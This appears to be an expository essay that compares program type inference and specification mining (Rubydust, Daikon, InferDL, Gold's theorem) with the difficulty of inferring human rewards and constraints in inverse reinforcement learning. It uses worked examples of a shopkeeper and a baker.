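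A program can have several maximal members. One example comes from Mahmoud (2023), in *Theory and Applications for Gradual Type Migration*:

```
succ ((fun y -> y) ((fun x -> x) true))
```

`succ` adds one to an integer, so the program will fail when it runs. A gradual checker still accepts it if the type of one parameter stays unknown. The programmer can annotate `x` as a truth value or `y` as an integer, but not both, because that would put a truth value directly where an integer belongs. The program therefore has two maximal annotations, which place the runtime error at different points.

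Other programs have no maximal annotation. If `?` stands for an unknown type, the parameter of `fun x -> x x` can have the type `? → int`, `(? → int) → int`, `((? → int) → int) → int`, and so on. Each type in this infinite series is more precise than the one before.

### Why every safe checker rejects working programs

All the questions above concern types, but a programmer usually cares more about what a program does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, such as whether the program ever returns a negative price. Whether the code contains an `if` is a syntactic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

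The reason is easiest to see with type errors. Let `p` be any program that makes no type errors of its own:

```
def f():
    p()
    return "ten" - 1
```

The last line subtracts a number from a piece of text, so `f` makes a type error exactly when `p` halts. A tool that could always determine whether `f` makes a type error could therefore determine whether `p` halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

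Suppose a checker always halts and is sound, meaning that every program it accepts is free of type errors. It must reject some error-free programs, because otherwise it would decide exactly which programs are error-free, which is impossible. In fact, it must reject infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, a designer could list them as exceptions and have a perfect checker.

W can decide typability because it is a syntactic property of programs rather than a semantic one. Two programs from the discussion of principal types both return `(3, true)`, but W accepts the one that uses `let` and rejects the one that passes `id` as a parameter. ML's designers replaced an undecidable question about a program's behaviour with a decidable one about its text, chosen so that every program W accepts is still safe.

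Instead of restricting the language in this way, a designer can keep it expressive and accept an approximate algorithm. Castagna and colleagues use one that is sound and always halts but misses some valid types. The remaining option is to ask the programmer for type annotations. In bidirectional typechecking, the checker infers types for some expressions and checks the rest against types it already has. If the programmer states that `fun id -> (id 3, id true)` has the type `(∀a. a → a) → (int, bool)`, the checker can give `id` the type `∀a. a → a` and then work out both calls. Dunfield and Krishnaswami (2013) note in *Complete and easy bidirectional typechecking for higher-rank polymorphism* that the method remains decidable even for very expressive type systems.

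### Checking a machine is a different problem

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also use Rice's theorem, to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs satisfy a given alignment function. Their proposed solution resembles that of the programming language ML. Developers could build systems that are aligned by construction from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, instead of testing arbitrary models afterwards. The researchers also want a guarantee that the model halts.

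Rice's theorem does not apply to a model with a fixed maximum input length and a fixed number of steps. Such a model has only finitely many possible runs, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, although in practice this would take far too much computation.

More importantly for value learning, Melo and colleagues assume that an alignment function is already given. They treat defining one that captures human values as a separate problem, which is the problem value learning is meant to solve.

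### What changes when the target is a reward

Suppose the shopkeeper has ten possible stock levels and chooses among three discounts. An algorithm has her complete policy and the transition probabilities, and assumes that she always acts optimally. Ng and Russell showed that the reward functions consistent with such a policy are the solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities. In this example there are 20 inequalities, one for each of the two alternative discounts at each stock level, and standard software can solve them quickly.

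The counterpart of typability is whether any reward function fits a person's behaviour. One always does, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The hard part is telling which of the fitting reward functions is the person's own, and more computing power won't help if the behaviour fits several equally well. The undecidability theorems for type inference therefore don't explain why value learning is hard, at least in this basic setting.

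Inference can become undecidable again if the algorithm may consider much richer explanations. Suppose it can use any program as the planner and any other as the reward function, and must find the shortest pair that reproduces her behaviour. No algorithm can do this in general, because the length of the shortest program that produces a given output is uncomputable. Fixing the planner in advance and limiting the possible rewards avoids the problem, much as ML avoids it by limiting its types.

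The trade-off between expressive hypotheses, automation and annotation does seem to carry over. If an algorithm assumes that the shopkeeper wants some weighted mix of high takings and short queues, it may be able to estimate the weights from her sales records alone, but it can't represent a wish to treat regular customers fairly. If its designers add fairness and a dozen other possible aims, many more combinations will fit the same records, and someone will probably have to ask her what she wants. More expressive types can make inference undecidable, but with more expressive rewards, the first problem is usually that there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

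This also affects what an annotation can do. The signature of `size` adds nothing that the code doesn't already determine, and the checker would reject a mistaken `Nested a -> Bool`. The annotation on `id` is closer to the shopkeeper's case, because the code allows two incomparable types and the programmer has to choose. Even there, the checker can confirm that the chosen type is valid, and a type only has to be valid. If the shopkeeper says she gives regulars a discount out of fairness, her records might fit that explanation no better than a wish to keep those customers from going to a competitor. The records could rule out a statement that conflicts with what she did, but only if the algorithm is right about how she plans.

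## Inferring rules from observed runs and demonstrations

Type inference usually works from a program's text, where every branch is visible. A value learner has only a record of observed behaviour. The closest equivalent in programming is inference from runs, in which a tool executes a program and infers types or rules from what happens.

This Ruby method shows what such a tool can miss:

```
def dispatch(parcel, express)
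  if express then parcel.weigh else parcel.stamp end
end
```

A checker that reads the text finds that `parcel` may need both a `weigh` and a `stamp` operation. A tool that observes only express orders detects `weigh` but gets no evidence that `stamp` matters.

Watching runs also has advantages. Ruby programs can build new methods out of pieces of text while they run, which is very hard to analyse in advance but easy to observe. A real run also never combines branches that can't occur together, whereas a static checker often has to allow for those combinations.

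### Types from test runs

*Dynamic Inference of Static Types for Ruby* (An, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2011) presents Rubydust, a tool that infers types from a program's tests. Rubydust gives a type variable to every method input, method result and object field. When a test calls a method, Rubydust wraps each incoming value in an object that carries the matching variable. Each use of the wrapped value adds a constraint on that variable. If the method calls `parcel.weigh`, the type of `parcel` must include a `weigh` method. If the method passes `parcel` to a second method, the type must also meet that method's requirements. After the tests, Rubydust solves the constraints and either prints the types or reports a conflict.

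These constraints come from how the code uses a value. Even if every test supplies a `Box` as `parcel`, Rubydust infers only that `parcel` must have certain methods, so an `Envelope` with the same methods is also acceptable.

An and colleagues prove that if the tests cover every path through every method of a class, the inferred types are sound for all later runs. This means that a run that respects the types never calls a method that an object lacks, except possibly on Ruby's empty value, `nil`. For `dispatch`, testing one express order and one ordinary order is enough.

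Covering every path through each method is much easier than covering every path through the program. Suppose a program calls ten methods in turn, and each has three independent yes-or-no branches. The program has $2^{30}$ paths, which is over a billion, but each method has eight, so the tests need to cover only 80. Covering each method's paths separately is enough because the type variables at a method's boundary combine what its different paths contribute.

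Loops complicate the count, since a loop can repeat any number of times. The researchers inspected their five test programs by hand and found that types stayed the same from one repetition to the next. None of the five test suites covered everything, but the types inferred for the methods they reached were correct, apart from one conflict that revealed a real bug. A text-encoding library takes an optional line width, and one test passed `false` to turn off line wrapping. Other tests ran code that converts the width to an integer, which can't be done with `true` or `false`. Every test succeeded because the method returns before the conversion when given `false`, but passing `true` would crash it.

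The theorem depends on having the program's text as well as its runs, because we need the text to count the paths and find the ones the tests missed. Nobody has a list of the branches in a person's decision-making, so we have no comparable way to tell when a value learner has observed enough behaviour.

RightTyper, a newer tool for Python, mostly records the types of the values themselves. It records the first five calls to each function, then only calls during brief, randomly timed windows (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025, *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper*). This adds about 27% to a program's running time. MonkeyType, an earlier tool, made the same programs roughly 25 times slower.

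RightTyper also handles the function `add`, which caused trouble for principal types. If some runs add two numbers and others join two strings, MonkeyType gives each input the type "number or string", which would allow adding a number to a string. RightTyper detects that the types of both inputs and the result always vary together, and infers that all three share one type, which is either number or string. If no run had joined strings, RightTyper would have inferred that `add` takes only numbers.

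To test RightTyper, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger removed the developers' annotations from five widely used Python packages and compared them with the types it inferred. RightTyper scored 77.2% on a measure of similarity, ahead of the language model GPT-4o at 72.6% and MonkeyType at 57.5%. Some of the remaining gap comes from branches that never ran, and some from developers who had written broader types than any run used, such as "any sequence of strings" where the runs supplied only lists. In those cases the annotation describes what the function is supposed to accept, which couldn't be inferred from the runs. RightTyper also has to discard types defined in test code, because tests often pass in mock objects that no real user would supply.

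### Properties that no run has broken

Daikon looks for properties more specific than types, such as "x is never zero" or "this list is sorted". Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) describe the method in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. Daikon fills in a fixed list of property forms with the variables available at the start and end of each procedure. It checks each statement against the recorded values and drops it at the first counterexample. It reports the remaining statements as "likely invariants" if they're unlikely to be coincidences.

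This could recover the part of the specification of `discount` that type inference missed. If a shop has called the function with rates spread between 0 and 1, Daikon might report the range the function's author intended. But if the shop has never taken more than 30% off, Daikon might report a range of 0 to 0.3, and nothing in the records would show that 0.4 is also fine.

Ernst and colleagues ran into the same problem with a textbook program that adds up an array. From runs on 100 random arrays, Daikon correctly found that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also found that the stated length must match the array's actual length, a condition the program needs but the textbook's formal specification had left out. But it also reported that arrays have between 7 and 13 elements and that no element is below −100. Those limits came from the random generator's settings, and both rules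 disappeared when the researchers drew the arrays from a different distribution.

To filter out coincidences, Daikon estimates how often a property would hold by chance. Suppose a variable can take *r* equally likely values, one of which is zero. The probability that zero never appears in *s* observations is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{s}$$

If a variable is equally likely to take any of 200 values, including zero, the probability that 100 observations all miss zero is about 61%, so the absence of zero means little. After 919 observations, the probability falls below 1%, the threshold in the 2001 experiments, and Daikon reports that the variable is never zero.

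Ernst and colleagues point out that this isn't the probability that the rule holds for all inputs, because the formula treats inputs as random and programmers don't choose tests at random. In an example from *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007), Daikon examined a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first, and reported that its items are never null (Java's marker for a missing object). The stack could hold null, but none of the tests added it. More tests of the same sort would have strengthened the statistical case for the rule even though the rule was false.

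A single bad run can also hide a correct rule. In the 2001 study, two programmers used Daikon to help them modify an undocumented text-replacement program. They expected one index always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported "smaller or equal". When they looked up the runs where the two were equal, they found that a pattern had been too long for its 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed this bug before, despite a suite of 5,542 tests. Daikon reported the weaker rule because the rule had to fit every run, including those with the bug.

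### When common behaviour counts as correct

One way to keep a rule despite a few bad runs is to count how often each behaviour occurs. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus assume that a program that has passed some tests usually uses its libraries correctly, so its common behaviour is correct.

They look for rules about the order of operations. A network server, for instance, must create a socket (an endpoint for connections), prepare it, accept connections, read and write on each one, and close everything afterwards. The tool takes logs of such calls as input and works in four steps:

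- It links each call that produces a value to the later calls that use it. An expert first has to specify which calls change an object's state and which depend on it.
- It cuts the log into short sequences of linked calls, and replaces particular values, such as socket number 7, with standard names so that similar sequences look alike.
- A learning algorithm builds a finite-state machine that can generate these sequences. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, in which each arrow stands for a call and has a weight for how often it occurs.
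- The tool removes the arrows that sequences rarely use, and a person checks what is left.

Suppose the server has a bug that occasionally makes it stop without closing its socket. If few sequences show this behaviour, the last step removes it from the rule, and another tool can then use the rule to find the bug.

The main experiment concerned X11, a windowing system. An X11 program that claims the current selection, such as copied text, must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. When Ammons and colleagues gave the miner logs from all their programs at once, it failed to find this rule because there were few logs and several broke the rule. They then added one program at a time, and an expert inspected each log that the current rule rejected. This produced a rule that closely matched the official documentation.

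Five of the 16 programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, but the other three used the selection mechanism for private communication, to which the rule didn't really apply. Frequency alone couldn't distinguish the bugs from the private uses. The assumption that common behaviour is correct also holds only if mistakes are rare, which is plausible for tested software but much less so for people, who can share a bad habit.

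### Why correct examples are not enough

Even an unlimited supply of correct examples may not determine a rule. Suppose a learner wants to know how many times a program may read from a connection before closing it. The candidate rules are "at most one", "at most two" and so on, as well as "any number". The learner sees a series of correct logs and guesses a rule after each. Every permitted number of reads eventually appears. In a model that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, the learner "identifies the rule in the limit" if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. The learner doesn't have to know when this has happened.

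No learner can succeed on every rule in this family. A learner shown only logs with at most one read must eventually guess "at most one", because that could be the true rule. If it is then also shown logs with two reads, it must eventually guess "at most two", and so on. Continued forever, this process covers every number of reads, so the learner gets a complete set of examples for "any number" but never stops changing its guess.

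A learner could avoid this by eventually switching to "any number" and keeping that guess. But if the true limit were, say, 50 and the learner switched too soon, it would fail, because no correct log can contradict a guess that is too permissive. More generally, Gold's theorem shows that no learner can identify every member of a family that contains all finite sets of examples and at least one infinite set.

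Ammons and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why exact mining is impossible even from bug-free logs. Cognitive scientists have connected it with an argument that children must have innate knowledge of language, since they rarely learn which sentences are wrong. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what exactly the theorem shows, but it does concern a demanding standard, in which the examples can arrive in the least helpful order and the final guess must be exactly right. Shafer (2021) explains in *Language Identification in the Limit* that such limitations help motivate a later definition of learning, which asks only for a rule that is probably approximately correct. But for the finite-state machines that Ammons and colleagues wanted, even a good approximation can be too hard to compute, so they used a fast method with no guarantee.

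In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which families of rules a learner can identify from correct examples alone. Each rule needs a finite "tell-tale" set of examples such that no stricter rule in the family allows them all, and there must be a procedure for listing these sets. The rule "at most three reads" has such a set, because a single log with three reads excludes "at most two". The rule "any number of reads" has none, because any finite set of logs has a largest number of reads, and a rule with that number as its limit would also allow them all. If you remove "any number" from the family, the learner can succeed by always guessing the strictest rule that fits. As with ML's types, making the language less expressive makes inference possible.

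The other remedy is to also show the learner forbidden logs, labelled as forbidden, so that it can discover when a guess is too permissive. It can then go through the candidate rules in a fixed order, keeping each one until an example contradicts it, which eventually leads to the right rule.

Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, learns a finite-state rule by querying a teacher about whether a particular sequence is allowed and whether its current hypothesis is the whole rule. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a sequence on which it fails. L* treats two histories as the same state until it finds a continuation that is allowed after one but not the other. For example, a program may close a file after opening it, but not after opening and closing it, so these two histories lead to different states. Each wrong hypothesis reveals at least one new state. If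 the smallest correct machine has *n* states, L* therefore produces at most *n* − 1 wrong hypotheses, and the total work grows polynomially with *n* and the length of the longest counterexample.

Running the program can often answer the first kind of question about software, but a person usually has to answer questions about human intentions. Few people could confirm that a proposed rule captures everything they want.

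A learner can also get counterexamples by acting on its guess. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, which infers rules in temporal logic, a notation with terms such as "always" and "eventually". In one example game, a player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. From two successful games and two failed ones, the system inferred that the player must eventually reach the goal and must never move up. The second rule separated the failures from the successes, but it was wrong. A controller built to follow it walked straight down into a hole.

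With that failure added, the system inferred a rule to avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more failure, it inferred the correct rule. The final rule refers to holes rather than particular squares, so it also works on boards with different layouts. Kouteili and colleagues report perfect win rates on new configurations across their benchmark games, from at most 20 examples. Learning from such failures is harmless in a simulated game, but it would be a bad way to find out what a person considers unacceptable.

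### Constraints from human demonstrations

People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually show it what to do and not what to avoid. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraints, meaning the states or actions the demonstrator has to avoid. It typically assumes the reward is known. Scobee and Sastry (2019) set out an influential version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

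Suppose a woman can walk to work by a short route worth −5 or a long one worth −8, where the numbers reflect only the time each takes. In Scobee and Sastry's model, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. She therefore takes the long route with probability

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-5} + e^{-8}} \approx 0.0474$$

An observer sees someone take the long route ten days in a row. If both routes were open, she would take the long one with probability 0.0474 each day, so the probability of ten in a row would be $0.0474^{10}$, or about 6 in $10^{14}$. If the short route were forbidden, the probability would be 1. The method therefore infers that the short route is forbidden.

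In larger problems, the algorithm looks for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. Without further restriction, the best answer would forbid everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. This is like always guessing the strictest rule in Gold's setting, and it would make the robot a pure imitator. Scobee and Sastry instead add one simple constraint at a time, such as a ban on a single location, and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit.

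The absence of an action is evidence of a ban only if the agent would otherwise have had a reason to take that action. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid from left to right, and the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm didn't infer this ban, because hardly any agent would have moved that way even without it.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first inferred a reward from walks across the empty space, then used the walks around the obstacle to infer constraints. The algorithm found a blocked area in the middle. It marked enough of the obstacle's squares to make the rest unlikely to be visited, but it also marked three squares that were clear.

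The walks across the empty space gave the researchers a good reason to trust their reward. An observer of the woman walking to work may have no such baseline. Suppose she likes the river beside the long route, and the view is worth 8 to her. The long route is then worth 0 in total, and the short route is still worth −5. She takes the long route with probability 0.993, and does so ten days in a row with probability 0.935. Her liking for the river fits the observations almost as well as a ban does, but the algorithm can't infer it because its designers fixed the reward as travel time alone.

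Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms in the field usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the rewards are known. Some of the surveyed methods try to infer both together, which brings back the ambiguity of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

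The strength of the conclusion also depends on how carefully we assume the woman chooses. If we multiply both rewards by 0.1, so that she responds less strongly to the difference in time, the probability of ten long walks in a row is about 2 in 10,000, which is still low but billions of times higher than before.

Even when the algorithm is right that she can't take the short route, it doesn't establish why. Scobee and Sastry's example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both count as constraints, and the difference hardly matters for predicting that car, but it matters a lot for a robot that is supposed to learn what people want. A robot car with a stronger engine should still obey the speed limit, but it needn't keep to the old engine's acceleration limit.

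Like Daikon, Scobee and Sastry's method also handles mistakes in the data poorly, because a single demonstration that breaks a constraint prevents the algorithm from inferring it. Some later methods use soft constraints, which limit the average penalty for undesirable behaviour and so allow occasional violations. The right constraint can also depend on context. Liu and colleagues describe cars merging on a highway, where a small gap can be safe in slow, heavy traffic but dangerous at speed or in bad weather. A minimum distance inferred from rush-hour driving on dry roads would be too short in a storm.

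Daikon's formula and the calculation about the two routes have the same structure. Each calculates how unlikely an absence would be if there were no rule, and infers a rule if it would be unlikely enough. Daikon uses random inputs as the comparison. Scobee and Sastry use someone who pursues a known reward, so they assume that an action must be forbidden if it would have increased the reward but nobody took it. When the comparison is wrong, the absence may have a different cause. Perhaps nobody thought to write the relevant test, or someone chose their route because they like looking at the river.

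More observations under the same conditions won't reveal this kind of error, but a change in conditions might. Daikon's false rule about array lengths disappeared when the researchers used different arrays. In the example of the woman walking to work, suppose roadworks make the long route worse by 10. If she has been taking it for the view, it's now worth −10 to her, and she should switch to the short route more than 99% of the time. If she keeps taking the long route, the evidence for a ban becomes much stronger.

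## Ambiguity: when several specifications fit the same behaviour

The woman who always takes the long route may be obeying a ban or enjoying the river, and her record alone doesn't settle which. Programs can be just as ambiguous, even to a tool that reads every line. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TYPYBENCH*, use this Python function as an example:

```
def greet(name):
    return f"Hello, {name}!"
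```

Python can turn almost any value into text, so `greet(42)` returns "Hello, 42!", and lists and dates work just as well. The most general type for the function's input is therefore "anything". This is correct, but judging by the parameter's name, the author almost certainly meant a string. An algorithm that looks only at what the function does with its input can't use that evidence, because renaming the parameter `x` wouldn't change what the function does.

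### Guessing types from names

The most general type can also be hard to read. *Sound, Heuristic Type Annotation Inference for Ruby* (Kazerounian, Ren and Foster, 2020) mentions an earlier tool that inferred that an input could be any object with the methods `>`, `<<`, `>>`, `&` and `^`, where a programmer would write `Integer`.

InferDL, a type inference tool for Ruby, starts with ordinary type inference and then tries a list of guesses wherever the result is too general. One guess is that a variable whose name ends in `count` holds an integer. Another is that a method whose name ends in a question mark returns a truth value, the usual Ruby convention. InferDL adds each guess to the constraints and solves them again. If the guess leads to a contradiction, InferDL discards it and tries the next one.

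One example is `find_answer`, a method in a web application for surveys. It takes two inputs, `response` and `question`, and uses only the `id` of each. This barely narrows down their types, since 48 classes in the application have an `id`. But the application also has classes called `Response` and `Question`, so InferDL guesses that these are the types, and both guesses are consistent with the code.

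Kazerounian and colleagues tried InferDL on four applications that programmers had already annotated. Ordinary inference produced types at least as precise as the programmers' own in 290 of 496 cases (58%), and adding InferDL's guesses raised that to 399 (80%). Of the 212 successful guesses, 193 were based on names, and more than half of those came from the question-mark convention. The researchers found no case in which a more specific type misrepresented what the programmer intended.

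A wrong guess could still pass the check, though. Suppose a parameter called `account_id` holds text such as "GB-1042", and the method only prints it. InferDL would guess an integer, and since integers can be printed too, the check would find no contradiction. It guarantees only that a guess is consistent with the code, not that it matches what the author meant.

*OptTyper* (Pandi, Barr and colleagues, 2020) learns naming conventions from existing code instead of listing them by hand. Its example is a function `addNum(start, end)` that returns `start + end`. Under the paper's simplified type rules, the inputs must be either both numbers or both strings. A neural network then estimates from each name how likely each type is.

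Suppose a model that guesses types from names gives `start` an 80% chance of being a number and a 20% chance of being a string, and gives `end` 45% and 55%. Choosing the likelier type for each separately would make one a number and the other a string, which breaks the rule that they share a type. Multiplying the probabilities gives "both numbers" a score of 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and "both strings" a score of 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, so numbers are the better choice. OptTyper does something similar for all the names in a program at once. It replaces true-or-false logic with arithmetic, so that "and" becomes multiplication, and uses an optimiser to search for types that satisfy the rules and suit the names. With the rules alone, the optimiser returned strings in this example only because of its starting point.

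Pandi and colleagues found that rules and names together worked much better than either alone. Their method uses approximations, so its answer can still break a rule. *Type Inference as Optimization* prevents this by treating the type rules as hard requirements and the names as preferences. It proves that its algorithm always stops, with either an error or a valid type.

Language models can draw on names, comments and conventions together. Dong and colleagues removed the type annotations from 50 Python projects and had models restore them one file at a time. They graded each answer by how many operations the model's type shares with the developer's. Answering "decimal" where the developer wrote "integer" scores 0.6, while "string" scores 0.06. GPT-4o had the highest average, at 0.80.

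But the answers often conflicted with each other. For example, a function might be annotated as returning a list of integers in one file while another file uses the result as a list of strings. A standard type checker found an average of 366 errors per repository in GPT-4o's annotations, compared with 142 in the developers' own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 127, with almost the same similarity score as GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was given three small repositories whole, its errors fell sharply (from 84 to 15 in one of them), although its similarity score also fell in two of the three. These models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the exact scores matter less than the kind of failure, in which a guess can be plausible where it stands but inconsistent with the other guesses.

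In all of this work, the type rules limit the possible answers and the names help to choose among them. Inverse reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart to the rules, but much less information that helps to choose among the remaining answers, as names do.

### Which rewards fit a policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a condition that a reward function must meet for an observed policy to be optimal, assuming that the reward depends only on the current state. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the fact that a policy is optimal if switching to another action wouldn't improve it in any state. Since every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, the comparison between actions depends only on the next state.

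Let $V(s)$ be the discounted reward that a person can expect from state $s$ onwards if she keeps to her policy $\pi$, and let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Her policy is optimal if, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The left side is the average value of the next state if she follows her policy, and the right side is the average if she does $a$ instead.

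To turn this into a condition on the reward, write $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities under her policy and $P_a$ for the table if she always took action $a$. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequality gives

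$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

for every action $a$, where each entry of the result must be at least zero. These are the linear inequalities behind the earlier example of the shopkeeper's ten stock levels.

Any constant reward, including zero, always satisfies these conditions because it makes the two sides of the first inequality equal. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the solutions. One, which Martin describes in a lecture on the method, is to prefer rewards that leave a large gap between the person's action and the second-best one. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is to add a penalty that pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. Both are reasonable ways to avoid an uninformative answer, but they rely on assumptions about what people's rewards look like that don't come from the behaviour.

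### Scaling and potential shaping

Many non-trivial reward functions also fit the same policy. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the ranking.

Suppose the shopkeeper runs a bakery and has flour for one last batch before the holidays. She can bake plain loaves and earn 6 today, or prepare sourdough, which earns nothing today and 10 tomorrow. If she discounts tomorrow's earnings by a factor of 0.9, the sourdough is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she makes sourdough. A second reward function pays 9 for preparing the dough, nothing for selling the sourdough, and still 6 for plain loaves. Sourdough is again worth 9, so this reward function explains her choice equally well.

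The second reward is a shaped version of the first. Potential shaping gives each state a number, $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and increases the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the state where the dough is ready has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Preparing the dough therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and selling the bread earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

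In effect, the person receives an advance on entering a state and repays it on leaving. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the term for the starting state remains. It is the same whatever the person does, so it can't affect which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) proves that scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward may alter it unless we know more about the environment.

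But the cancellation depends on the discount rate. Suppose a scheduling system takes over from the baker and plans with a rate of 0.5. Under the first reward, the sourdough is worth only 5, so the system should bake plain loaves, but under the second it is still worth 9, so the system should bake sourdough. The system can't infer which reward to use from what she did at 0.9.

### Two rewards and a new option

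A change in the options can cause the same problem. At closing time the baker has ten loaves left. She can either hold a half-price sale, which sells four loaves, and put the other six in the bin, or leave all ten at the back door for the refuse collectors. She nearly always holds the sale.

One possible reward is 1 for every loaf sold, and another is 1 for every loaf eaten. Both give the sale a value of 4 and the back door a value of 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, both rewards imply that she holds the sale with probability

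$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.982$$

Since the two rewards assign the same number to everything she can do, even a million evenings of data would fit them equally well.

Then a charity starts collecting bread from the back door. If she leaves all ten loaves there, people now eat them all, but she sells none. The sale is still worth 4 under either goal, but the back door is worth 0 if she wants to sell bread and 10 if she wants people to eat it. A system that had learned her reward from the old records would have to recommend either the sale or the back door.

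### What each planner leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove exactly how much ambiguity remains under the three usual planners with unlimited data. For these results, they also assume that the person's behaviour matches the planner.

For Boltzmann-rational people, and for those who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution can change the rewards for particular outcomes as long as the expected reward of each action stays the same, so it can give any reward to an outcome that never occurs. Before the charity arrived, "the charity collects the bread" was such an outcome, which is why the records fit both of the baker's possible rewards.

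Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Every reward that fits the behaviour therefore ranks all policies correctly there, and Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity in this case unproblematic.

Optimal behaviour reveals less than imperfect behaviour, provided we know how the person makes mistakes. It identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest, except in trivial cases such as a single state with two actions. Suppose the baker has three options worth 4, 3 and 0. If she always acts optimally, she always takes the first, and we can't tell from her records whether the second is nearly as good or much worse. Even if two options were equally good, we couldn't tell if she always took the same one. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational, she takes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second and 55 times as often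 as the third, and we can infer from these ratios how much she values each option relative to the others.

Ambiguity is a much bigger problem when someone uses the inferred reward under different conditions. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three planners, a reward that fits the behaviour may recommend the wrong policy if the transition probabilities change in even a single state. The same holds for any change in the discount rate, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next. In either case, some of the rewards that fit are as far apart as possible on their 0 to 1 scale of distance between rewards.

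Even a 1% change in what happens at the back door can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the charity comes only one evening in a hundred. Because this had never happened before, the old records are consistent with a reward of 1,000 for that outcome and also with a reward of −1,000. Leaving the bread at the back door is then worth either 10 or −10, compared with 4 for the sale.

These theorems show only that such extreme rewards fit the data. A sensible algorithm probably wouldn't choose one, because it would be built on the assumption that people don't care that much about a few loaves. That assumption may well be right, but like the naming conventions in type inference, it comes from outside the record.

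### Watching the same person in different situations

One way to separate the two explanations for the sale is to keep watching after the charity arrives. If the baker switches to the back door, she probably wants people to eat the bread. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that, for people who maximise reward plus randomness, seeing how someone acts on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determines the reward up to an added constant. That constant doesn't affect any choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that Amin and colleagues also found in 2017 that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity.

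The important condition is that the environments are "sufficiently different". The remaining candidates must predict different behaviour in the new environment. Watching the baker at a second shop would add nothing if it also had only a sale and a refuse collection. In practice, the person must also want the same things in the new environment, and few observers can change someone else's discount rate to see what happens.

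Observing more people can reduce the ambiguity, as can observing more environments. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several people who pursue the same reward imperfectly. Their method needs an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new person spends enough time on states and actions that nobody else has tried and the limit on their shortfall is tight enough.

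They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcut portals, using demonstrators who each knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so lower is better. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty, although none of the demonstrators was close to optimal. A standard maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted a single reward to everyone's combined behaviour and so treated the common detours as things people wanted.

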